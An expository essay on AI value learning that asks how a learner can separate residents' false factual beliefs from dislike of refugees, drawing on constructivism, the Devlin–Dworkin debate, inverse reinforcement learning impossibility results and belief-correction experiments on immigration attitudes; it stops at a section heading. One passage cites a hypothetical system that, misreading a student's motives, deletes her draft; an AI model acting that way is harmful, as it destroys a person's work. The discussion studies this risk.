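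Anti-realists deny that moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, but some still allow for moral mistakes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the philosopher Sharon Street's *constructivism*, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral views. In a simple version, the moral facts are the views people would settle on after reflecting with full information. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If this reflection would eliminate the belief, the belief is false by a standard that comes from people's own attitudes.

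B could be mistaken in this way. Suppose B also believes that it is fair to judge people only by what they do, and on reflection would give up the contempt rather than this principle. Then the contempt is an error by B's own standards. But someone whose contempt agreed with everything else they believed would not be mistaken, unless the procedure also started from other people's views. Constructivists therefore have to decide whose views to include.

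Other anti-realists stay closer to Hume. *Quasi-realists* think that moral statements express attitudes, but that people can still speak as if there were moral facts. Quasi-realists can call B mistaken, but in doing so they express their own disapproval. A value learner that accepted this view could not check B's contempt against an independent fact, as it can check A's crime estimate. It would need a moral reason to discount B's preference, such as Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

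A learner might try to avoid this dispute by looking at where an attitude came from. If you discovered that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes that belief, you would no longer have a good reason to hold it, even though it could still be true. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped people's values, and it favoured whatever helped them reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. Some of these arguments cover all moral beliefs, while others cover only a few, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

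Dale and Saad consider what such arguments mean for AI systems that follow human values. They suggest that if discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders have thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, a system that adds up preferences might exclude those people's preferences. This could exclude more than Harsanyi's filter, which leaves out only the hostility.

However, debunking is a poor basis for excluding B, because it removes B's justification for thinking that refugees matter less without showing that they matter equally. Dale and Saad also warn that a system trained to reject in-group favouritism might reject sound beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Beliefs about fairness may have evolved too, because they helped people cooperate, so discrediting contempt but not fairness requires a further reason. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing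 their values too little, because a wrong change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, whereas a dangerous system would not become safe by making a right one.

### Feelings that fit and feelings that do not

Many philosophers now think, contrary to Hume, that emotions represent their objects as being a certain way. Fear represents its object as dangerous and disgust represents its object as contaminating, and an emotion *fits* if its object is that way. Yao (2024) explains in *Priorities* that, according to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, a person who calls something disgusting is claiming that disgust would be a fitting response to it.

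A feeling can therefore be wrong about its object even when the person's beliefs are right. For example, a resident might accept that the hostel will hardly affect crime but still feel afraid whenever a group of refugees walks past. This resident has neither A's false belief nor B's hostility. Repeating the crime figures would probably not help, though a few uneventful months might. A learner should treat the fear as distress to relieve rather than as evidence of danger.

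Fear can also fit its object but be too strong. A's estimate of the risk implies an expected loss from crime of 5, but the true risk implies only 0.2. If fear should be proportional to expected loss, some fear is fitting, but only a twenty-fifth of what A feels.

Yao also repeats D'Arms and Jacobson's warning from 2000 that whether an emotion fits its object is a different question from whether it is morally right to feel it. Anyone who infers one answer from the other may be committing what they called the *moralistic fallacy*. Envy may fit when a rival has something good that you lack, even if it is wrong to be envious. A review of their later book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

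So showing that disgust at refugees is cruel does not show that it is unfitting. If the hostel has an outbreak of scabies, a contagious skin infestation, reluctance to shake hands fits the facts, even if the refugees find it humiliating. It stops fitting once doctors have treated the outbreak. An unfitting feeling isn't necessarily immoral either. Someone who survived an attack by foreign soldiers may flinch on hearing the same accent from a harmless neighbour. The fear does not fit the neighbour, but it isn't a moral failing.

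Facts about refugees can settle whether fear and disgust fit them. To resent people is to see them as having done wrong, so resentment does not fit refugees who have wronged nobody. Contempt is harder to assess because it involves seeing people as inferior, and whether anyone is inferior in the relevant sense is a moral question. If that question has a true answer, the answer bears directly on whether contempt fits, so appealing to it is not a fallacy. Plain dislike may not involve seeing people as anything in particular. If B avoids refugees the way some people avoid parties, it is hard to see how B's dislike could be mistaken.

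### Whether widespread feeling has authority of its own

The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that strong feelings could carry authority if enough people shared them. In 1957 a government committee had recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be crimes, on the grounds that private morality is not the law's business. In *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin (1959) replied that a society is a community of ideas and will disintegrate without a common morality. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect that morality, just as it uses the law against treason.

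Devlin proposed finding the common morality by asking what any twelve people on a jury would agree about after discussion. They would not need arguments, since his reasonable man is "not expected to reason about anything" and may judge largely by feeling. Devlin thought no society could do without intolerance, indignation and disgust, which he called the forces behind the moral law.

Devlin said that a majority's dislike of a practice is not nearly enough to justify banning it, and that disgust matters only if it is "deeply felt and not manufactured". He thought people should consider calmly whether they find a practice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence. He also wanted as much individual freedom as a society could allow without losing its integrity, and advised lawmakers to act slowly because a later generation might be more tolerant. But if the revulsion was genuine, he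 did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate the practice. One of his examples was cruelty to animals, which few people minded until fairly recently. Now almost everyone finds it disgusting, and nobody proposes to allow it in private.

Devlin was writing about conduct, so his argument does not directly cover dislike of people for being refugees. It could still give authority to a town's revulsion at a group's customs, whatever the revulsion was based on. Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* explains that he thought a common morality holds a society together because people share it, not because it is good. Hart objected that Devlin would let society enforce moral views that come from ignorance or prejudice.

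In *Wolność a moralizm*, the Polish translation of a chapter of *Taking Rights Seriously*, Ronald Dworkin (1966) accepts for the sake of argument that a society may act on its moral convictions to protect institutions it values, but he thinks Devlin misunderstands what a moral conviction is. In what Dworkin calls the anthropological sense, a group's morality includes whatever attitudes the group has, so one can say that the morality of Nazi Germany was based on prejudice. But people also use "moral position" in a narrower sense, to distinguish convictions from prejudices and matters of taste. If someone votes against a candidate for being homosexual, those who disagree may respect the vote, but only if it expresses a moral position in this narrower sense.

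Dworkin listed four kinds of reason that do not support a moral position. The examples from the hostel debate are invented.

| Kind of reason | Why Dworkin excludes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | It treats people as morally inferior because of traits they cannot help | "People born there deserve less respect" |
| Personal aversion | A moral position should justify the feeling, not the other way round | "The sight of them makes me sick" |
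| Rationalisation | It relies on a false claim so implausible that it violates the speaker's usual standards of evidence | "Their cooking will poison the whole street" |
| Repeating others | The speaker has no reasons of their own | "Everyone knows they are trouble" |

A person who gives a better reason must also sincerely accept the principle behind it and apply it consistently. Someone who condemns homosexuality because the Bible does cannot ignore the Bible's other commands without a principled explanation. A resident who says newcomers should not use services they never paid for should also object to wealthy pensioners who move in from abroad.

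Dworkin did not expect people to have a further reason for everything. Most people cannot explain why it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering, but they believe it is wrong in itself, and he counted that as a reason. Opposition to cruelty to animals, which was Devlin's example, can therefore pass his test, but the disgust of a resident who cannot say why refugees disgust him does not, because few people believe that being a refugee could be wrong in itself.

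Dworkin thought that lawmakers who apply this test are following the community's principles rather than imposing their own refined views, because the community itself believes that prejudice and personal aversion do not justify restricting other people's freedom. His test therefore depends on what the community believes. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* quotes his definition of prejudices as judgments that "take into account considerations our conventions exclude". By this definition, a racist judgment might not be a prejudice in a society whose conventions allowed people to judge others by race, though a moral realist could still condemn it.

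The test also misses ordinary factual mistakes. A greatly overestimates the risk of crime, but anyone who has read enough alarming news stories could honestly make this mistake, so A is not rationalising. Devlin would probably not have disregarded A's view either. In the preface to a later edition of his lectures, which Dworkin discusses, he allowed lawmakers to reject irrational beliefs, but his example was the belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. A learner has to compare A's estimate with the crime figures to find the error.

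Most criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s thought that Hart had won the argument with Devlin, but Devlin has since gained supporters. Gerald Dworkin (1999), in *Devlin Was Right*, argued that lawmakers may treat an act's immorality as a reason to prohibit it, even apart from any harm it does. Murphy (1999), in *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty*, largely agreed, though it disturbed him to do so. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue about the debate thought Devlin had the stronger case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* also suggests that principled limits to the law are hard to find. But even if lawmakers may enforce morality, it doesn't follow that they may treat widespread feeling as proof of what is immoral. Gerald Dworkin's argument supports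 only the first claim, so it does not help B.

### When dislike produces the belief

Ronald Dworkin's category of rationalisation includes false beliefs that people hold about a group because they already dislike it. The reasons such people give can be misleading. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum observed in *Sexual Orientation and Constitutional Law* that campaigners against same-sex marriage and anti-discrimination laws had once appealed openly to disgust. They switched to other arguments when many people came to find such appeals unacceptable, but Nussbaum thought the disgust had only "gone underground".

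One way to find out whether a belief supports a dislike or results from it is to correct the belief. The dislike should fade if it depended on the belief, but if the dislike produced the belief, a new belief is likely to replace the corrected one. Researchers run at least part of this test when they correct people's factual beliefs and then measure their preferences.

Suppose three residents each share A's false belief about crime and also dislike refugees. The dislike lowers the hostel's value to each by 4, to −7. All three accept the true figure when they see it. The table compares them with A, who has no such dislike.

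| What keeps the resident opposed | Before | Just after the correction | Some months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief only (A) | −3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| False belief, and a dislike that depends on it | −7 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| False belief, and an unrelated dislike | −7 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Dislike that produces false beliefs | −7 | −2.2 | −7 |

The last resident has given up the belief about crime but now expects the hostel to lower house prices, with an expected loss of 4.8. A survey taken just after the correction would show no difference among the three residents who dislike refugees. They differ only later, when one has lost the dislike, another has kept it, and the third has found a new reason for it.

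The test shows what sustains a dislike now, but not how it began. A dislike that began with a false belief about crime but no longer depends on it would give the same result as one that never had anything to do with crime.

A new objection is not always a rationalisation. People often have several reasons and mention only the most important one, so a resident who brings up house prices after hearing the crime figures may have been worried about them all along. Asking for every objection beforehand would help, because an objection already on the list cannot have been invented to replace the one that was corrected. Dworkin's consistency requirement suggests another check. If a student hostel would have the same effect on house prices, a resident who is worried about prices should object to it too. The test also works only if the resident accepts the correction, since someone who distrusts the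 police and rejects their figures has not given up the old belief.

If a resident replaces each corrected objection with another false one, the corrections will not change what the resident wants, and the learner faces the same moral question as with B. The learner should still check each new objection, because people who dislike refugees can be right about other things. If such a resident warns that the hostel's drains will flood the street, the town should inspect the drains.

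## Whether a learner can tell a false belief from a dislike

The hostel example specifies what each resident believes and feels. A real value learner would have to infer this from what residents do and say. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make someone's behaviour sensible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of the method. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver doesn't need to know what the driver cares about, as long as the robot drives well. Someone who wants to know the driver's preferences, as a value learner does, needs the right reward function.

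The method needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how someone with given wants would act. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

β measures how consistently the person picks the better option, and a person with a β of zero chooses at random. With a β of 1, resident A, for whom the hostel is worth −3, would vote for it about 5 per cent of the time, and resident B, for whom it is worth −2.2, about 10 per cent of the time. Given enough votes, a learner could estimate both totals.

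Each resident's total in the example is 2 − 10*p* − *d*, where *p* is the resident's estimate of the chance of more crime and *d* is the strength of their dislike. Any values of *p* and *d* that satisfy 10*p* + *d* = 4.2 give the same total as B's. The table compares B, in the bottom row, with two residents who vote the same way as B on the hostel.

| Believed chance of more crime | Dislike | Value of hostel | Value of crime insurance | Value of hostel with compensation | Value of hostel at the true chance |
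|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0 | −2.2 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.12 | 3 | −2.2 | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 0.02 | 4 | −2.2 | 0.2 | −2 | −2.2 |

A learner that assumes everyone knows the facts will put all three residents in the bottom row and treat their errors as dislike.

Other observations can tell them apart. If a resident puts the chance of more crime at 0.42, the learner can subtract 4.2 and find that no dislike remains. It could also look at how much residents will pay for insurance that pays out 10 if crime rises, since their feelings about refugees don't affect what the insurance is worth to them. If the town promised to compensate everyone in full for any rise in crime, beliefs about crime would no longer matter, and only the first resident would vote for the hostel. The last column shows the result of announcing the true figure and asking again, assuming everyone accepts the figure.

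None of these observations is conclusive. Residents may exaggerate their fears to win an argument, buy insurance because of a burglary last year, or doubt that the town will pay.

The learner also has to record why people want things. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. If a program concludes that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, its model will leave out her wish to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes dividing the value of an outcome into its value for its own sake and the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. In the hostel formula, *d* belongs to the first part and 10*p* to the second, and new crime figures should change only 10*p*.

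### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

These observations help only if residents' words and choices mean roughly what they seem to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot establish this, however much of it a learner sees. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *F*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including false beliefs and biases. The resulting policy, π, specifies what the person would do in every situation:

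F(R) = π

The learner has the complete policy π and must infer the planner *F* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. B might want refugees as neighbours but have a planner that makes B vote no regardless. Survey answers and votes cast after a correction do not help, because they are part of π and this planner reproduces them too.

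A system that acts without knowing the reward function therefore risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann, building on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, showed that for any policy the system follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference would help here, measuring the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

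- The person wants nothing and just follows π.
- At every moment, the person wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it.
- At every moment, the person most wants to avoid what π prescribes, and does it anyway.

If an explanation fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd explanations, so each of them is at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

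Another explanation also fits the behavior and is almost as simple as the true one. Someone who wants *R* and pursues it well behaves the same way as someone who wants the opposite of *R* and always chooses what he least wants. The second explanation differs from the first by only two minus signs. In resident A's case, it would be that he wants more crime and less trade, and always votes for the option he least wants.

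Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, but the argument about mirror images doesn't depend on it. Someone could invent a programming language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

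### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share what they call *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. A value learner cannot get these assumptions from observation alone, so its designers have to add them.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is a poker player, Alice, who can beat any hand Bob might have except one unlikely one. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better cards. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice one could tell them apart by seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's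 cards. This is like asking residents again once they have the crime figures, and it works because we assume that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked which assumptions a learner needs if it isn't told which biases to expect. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. That is not enough by itself, since Alice's mirror image would be equally consistent. They therefore also assumed either that the person comes close to choosing the best option or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some situations.

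Knowing what people want in some situations could help a learner interpret residents' views on the hostel. Almost everyone wants to avoid burglary, so what residents spend on locks is evidence of how much crime they expect. But someone who judges the risk of crime sensibly when buying a lock may badly misjudge it when the subject is refugees. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

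Shah and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were overconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network tried to learn how each person planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the harm from the network's inaccuracies far outweighed the benefit, even when it was given some of the rewards. They still thought that assuming the wrong bias could be dangerous. In one example, a student underestimates how long a paper will take and works on it late into the night. A system that attributed this to a love of late-night writing might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

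When a person's goal is known, behaviour can reveal their beliefs. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a player look for keys to reach a treasure chest. The keys were hidden in boxes, and the player sometimes opened an empty one and had to change plans. Since the player obviously wanted the chest, going to a box was evidence that the player believed, often falsely, that it held a useful key.

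A learner can also estimate beliefs from what a person has had the chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that does this by monitoring someone in a household. In one simulated scenario, the robot's estimates were closer to the person's beliefs than those beliefs were to the truth. However, the simulated person had perfect perception and recognised objects as the robot did. Real residents skim the newspaper and misremember it, so receiving the crime figures is weak evidence that a resident knows them.

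### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only certain kinds of person. Each possible person θ has a set of beliefs, a set of preferences, a degree of impatience and a level of randomness. Some of them foresee their own future temptations and others do not. For each combination, the algorithm calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed actions, and then applies Bayes' rule:

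P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The last term is the prior probability of the combination. The candidates don't include people who ignore their preferences or pursue the opposite of what they want, which rules out the absurd explanations.

The same calculation can show how much a learner gains from a second observation. Of the 60 residents who oppose the hostel, 40 are like A and 20 are like B. Suppose that 60 per cent of the A residents and 10 per cent of the B residents buy a new lock. Then 24 A residents and 2 B residents have new locks, so an opponent with a new lock has a 24/26, or 92 per cent, chance of being an A resident. The opponents without a new lock are 16 A residents and 18 B residents, and the learner can hardly tell them apart. Its confidence also depends on the two percentages, which it would have to get from some other source.

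Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm with human judges. In one case, a person walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was closer to the starting point. When judges knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen earlier trips to the café, they favoured temptation as the explanation. Other judges had neither piece of information and explained the route in their own words. They more often suggested that the walker did not know the closer shop was open, or preferred the other one. The algorithm's three most probable explanations matched the three that these judges gave most often.

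In another test, a person chose doughnuts on two trips out of three. The algorithm still put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because the person took a detour on the third trip that made sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. A learner that only counted choices would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

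These tests measure agreement with human judges, and the walkers were invented, so nobody could check the inferences against what a real person wanted. Also, 54 per cent is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the algorithm. Human judgement would be an even less reliable standard in the hostel case, because judges who are quick to see hostility in strangers would reward an algorithm for doing the same. Evans and colleagues said that finding a different standard was a priority.

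### Small errors in the model of the person

Every behavioural model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and a distance of 0.5 means they have almost nothing in common.

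One of the paper's theorems covers mistakes about the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Suppose a learner interprets someone's behaviour using one transition function, but the behaviour depended on a slightly different one. Skalse and Abate proved that, for almost any sensible behavioural model, the error in the inferred reward function then can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however small the difference between the two transition functions.

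In the hostel example, suppose the learner assumes that residents correctly put the chance of more crime at 0.02, but they actually put it at 0.03. One resident values the hostel at 2 without more crime and at −8 with it. Another values it at 22 without more crime and at −988 with it.

| Values without and with more crime | Total at 0.02 | Total at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 22 and −988 | 1.8 | −8.3 |

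The error hardly matters for the first resident. The second resident votes no. The learner assumes this resident already has the right figure, so it infers that the opposition is informed. But the resident would support the hostel if someone corrected their estimate by one percentage point. A small error about what a person believes can therefore make a preference based on a false belief look like mere dislike.

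Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for mistakes about how much people discount the future. But by their measure, mistakes about β, which describes how erratic people are, do no harm, because they change how strong a person's preferences seem but not how the person ranks the options. A learner that misjudges what people believe has no such guarantee.

These worst-case results allow for reward functions as extreme as the second resident's. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some of these functions might restore a guarantee, provided the true one is kept. They also report 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them. The theorems are a good reason not to trust a learner that infers dislike from votes alone, but they do not imply that better models are useless.

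A model can also leave out a relevant belief. A resident who likes refugees and knows the crime figures might still vote no because he expects his neighbours to sell their houses. A learner that doesn't model this expectation could attribute his vote to dislike of refugees. *MA-UITD* (2026) presents a method for inferring what interacting agents want that accounts for what each expects the others to do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who evaluate AI systems.

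### People who are still learning

Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, but people often correct their own mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. An observer sees which films the person picks but not how much the person enjoys them.

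What the observer can learn depends on how the person improves. In one case, the person's *regret*, the total enjoyment lost by not always choosing the best option, grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average loss approaches zero. The observer can then simply predict that the person's latest choice is the best one. In the basic setting, where each choice is between the same options, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this rule loses at most 1 more than the person's regret. But they also proved that no method can guarantee good estimates of how much the person likes each option. Someone who settles on thrillers may never watch anything else, and their choices would then not show whether comedies are a close second.

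The observer can learn more if the person chooses according to the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of the options approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then infer how much the person likes each option from how often they choose it. With a β of 1, for example, someone who watches thrillers twice as often as comedies values thrillers about 0.69 more, the natural logarithm of 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates based on these frequencies become accurate over time. They conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of accuracy.

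A learner that watches people for long enough could therefore let their experience correct some of their false beliefs. This works for films because people find out what they have chosen. But if the A residents' side wins the vote, the town never opens a hostel, so they never learn that it would not have raised crime.

### How economists confuse mistakes with prejudice

Economists have faced the same problem in studying discrimination. They traditionally distinguish *taste-based* discrimination, in which an employer dislikes a group, from *statistical* discrimination, in which an employer correctly believes that the group is less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that employers may also be wrong about a group. An employer who never hires from it may not find out. Bohren and colleagues found 105 empirical papers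 on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the discrimination came from taste or belief, but only 7 tested for inaccurate beliefs.

The usual test compares how employers treat two groups with how well the groups actually perform, and attributes any mismatch to taste. If employers have false beliefs, the test wrongly classifies the resulting discrimination as prejudice. Bohren and colleagues draw *isodiscrimination curves*, each of which joins the combinations of beliefs and preferences that produce the same amount of discrimination. For the hostel, the pairs that satisfy 10*p* + *d* = 4.2 form one such curve.

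They show that asking employers what they believe can identify the employer's preferences. Another method is to vary how much employers know about each applicant. Suppose an employer hires people whose expected ability is at least *u*, but has a low opinion of a group and so demands higher test scores from its members. If the employer sees *x* scores for each applicant, the average score needed is

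u + k/x

where *k* is the effect of the low opinion. The effect shrinks because the employer relies less on the group's reputation as evidence about the individual accumulates. If the employer demands 7.3 from one score and an average of 6.75 from two, then *k* is 1.1 and *u* is 6.2. If *u* is lower for another group, the employer has a preference between the groups that more scores would not remove. The extra evidence must be of the same kind, because the employer may think that a different kind of evidence, such as a school record, is more reliable for one group than for the other.

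Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they recruited 589 people in the United States and India through an online marketplace as workers to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers and each saw the profiles of 20 workers. The profiles gave the worker's country, sex and age, along with details such as a favourite film, but not the worker's score. The employers named the most they would pay to hire each worker, in cents, and earned one cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired. They then estimated the average score of each group.

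| Gap | Pay | Actual score | Believed score | Pay minus actual score | Pay minus believed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans over Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 | −2.79 | 0.58 |
| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Younger over older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

Employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans, although Americans scored about as well or slightly better. Under the usual test, this would count as prejudice against Americans. But employers believed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the difference in pay. After accounting for that belief, the remaining 0.58 suggests, if anything, a slight preference for Americans.

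The employers then saw the true averages and priced ten more workers each. The gap in favour of Indians halved, from 2.14 to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to about 1.7, because men's lead in the scores was larger than employers had thought. One would expect both changes if the employers were acting on their beliefs about scores. Researchers have since tried similar corrections on many political and social questions.

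The employers estimated the scores after setting the pay, so some may have chosen estimates that justified their offers. Bohren and colleagues offered half of the employers a bonus for accuracy, but that half gave almost the same answers as the rest. The last column of the table is also not a pure measure of taste. All three belief gaps are larger than the pay gaps, and cautious employers might change pay by less than one cent for each point of difference. Some may have thought it fair to pay men and women similar amounts.

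The experiment also made prejudice less likely to appear, because employers never met the workers and knew that researchers were watching. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how much discrimination in real workplaces comes from false beliefs. They are also much better evidence about groups than about individuals. Employers' beliefs about a group correlated only 0.10 to 0.15 with what they offered its members, so a stated belief would be weak evidence of why any one employer made a low offer.

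## What people want after their facts are corrected

Political scientists and economists have run many experiments on attitudes to immigrants that resemble the one in which employers learned the workers' true scores. They usually divide people at random into two groups, show only one group the correct figures, and then compare what the groups believe and want.

### The number of immigrants

Americans in one survey guessed that 28 per cent of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12 per cent. People who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so a correction might soften their views. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven experiments over 11 years. They usually gave the correction by mentioning a news story in which the Census Bureau estimated that about 12 in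 every 100 people were immigrants. Some participants guessed the figure first, which made the correction more obvious.

Seeing the correct figure changed what people believed. Sides wrote in Good Authority that estimates in one experiment fell by 6 points among people who only read the figure and by 11 points among those who had guessed first. But attitudes did not change consistently. In a 2016 draft covering four of the experiments, Hopkins and colleagues reported how much immigration people wanted on a scale from 1 (increase it a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then saw the figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for people who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make people want less immigration. In 2008, people who read the figure averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for people who guessed, so it seemed to have the opposite effect. Two larger experiments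 in 2010, with 957 and 906 people, gave a combined difference of 0.10 toward less immigration, which could easily be chance.

The people with the wildest guesses did not change their minds the most, though we would expect them to if overestimates caused the opposition. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may oppose immigration for other reasons and then give a number that fits. The number may also have been the wrong fact to correct. Resident A, who opposes the hostel because of crime, would have no reason to reconsider on learning how many refugees live in the country.

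### What immigrants are like

In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) asked Americans to estimate five figures: what share of the population were immigrants, what share were undocumented immigrants, and how many immigrants were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half of the participants then saw all five of their answers next to the official figures. The errors were large. The first sample, of 1,193 people, put immigrants' unemployment rate at about 24 per cent, when it was about 6 per cent.

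Grigorieff and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The table compares people who saw the figures with people who did not. Positive numbers mean more favourable views of immigrants. The second sample had 802 people, and 88 per cent of them answered again four weeks later.

| Sample | Beliefs the figures addressed | Wanting more legal immigrants | All five policy questions |
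|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Second, four weeks later | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Beliefs changed much more than preferences. The first two values in the last column are too small to distinguish from no effect, but the third is large enough. Over the four weeks, the effect on beliefs shrank but the effect on preferences did not. People may remember the conclusion they drew from a figure after they begin to forget the figure itself.

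In Grigorieff and colleagues' combined samples, Republicans' policy views became more favourable by about 0.16, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Republicans started out more negative, so they had more to correct. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reject facts that conflict with their politics. But the figures had no clear effect on how many people signed a real petition for more residence permits. They increased donations to a pro-immigrant charity by 42 cents, or 36 per cent, in the second sample, but had no clear effect in the first.

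Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed a survey from the United States and 12 other countries in which some people learned only the true number of immigrants. Those people were less likely to say there were too many, but they were no less worried about immigration and wanted the same policies. This agrees with the results of Hopkins and colleagues and suggests the two teams disagree less than their headlines imply.

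Facts about immigrants change people's preferences in some experiments but not in others. *Intervening in Anti-Immigrant Sentiments* describes an experiment on 2,049 Americans in which facts about immigrants' effect on crime, jobs and taxes each increased support for immigration, apparently by changing the beliefs they addressed. Facts about how immigrants learn English changed neither beliefs nor preferences. In *Immigration Beliefs and Economic Concerns* (2022), statistics about immigrants reduced worries about the welfare state, which were still lower five to eight weeks later. But in *Correcting Citizens' Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants* (2020), Jørgensen and Osmundsen corrected people's beliefs in Denmark about immigrants' numbers, crime and use of welfare without changing what they wanted the government to do.

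### A statistic and a story

In *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed 22,506 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. To compare facts with a story, they showed some respondents one of three short videos. One gave the true share of immigrants in the country, another showed where immigrants came from, and the third followed a hard-working immigrant through her day, without statistics.

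People who saw no video overestimated the share of immigrants by 17 points on average. The first video reduced this error by 5 points, and the proportion of people within a point of the truth rose from 4 to 27 per cent. Support for immigration rose by only 0.04 standard deviations. The video about origins corrected some errors about where immigrants came from but had almost no effect on support. The story raised support by 0.07 standard deviations and made people 5 points less likely to say that poor immigrants are poor because they don't try hard enough.

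When Alesina and colleagues surveyed some of the Americans again one to two weeks later, the story's effect on beliefs was almost unchanged, but the effect of learning the true share of immigrants had disappeared.

A value learner should be careful about copying the video, even though it was the more effective method. One hard-working woman is weak evidence about millions of immigrants, and a video about a lazy immigrant might have shifted opinions just as far in the other direction. Fewer people changed their minds after seeing the statistic, but those changes are more likely to be corrections.

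### Why preferences can stay the same

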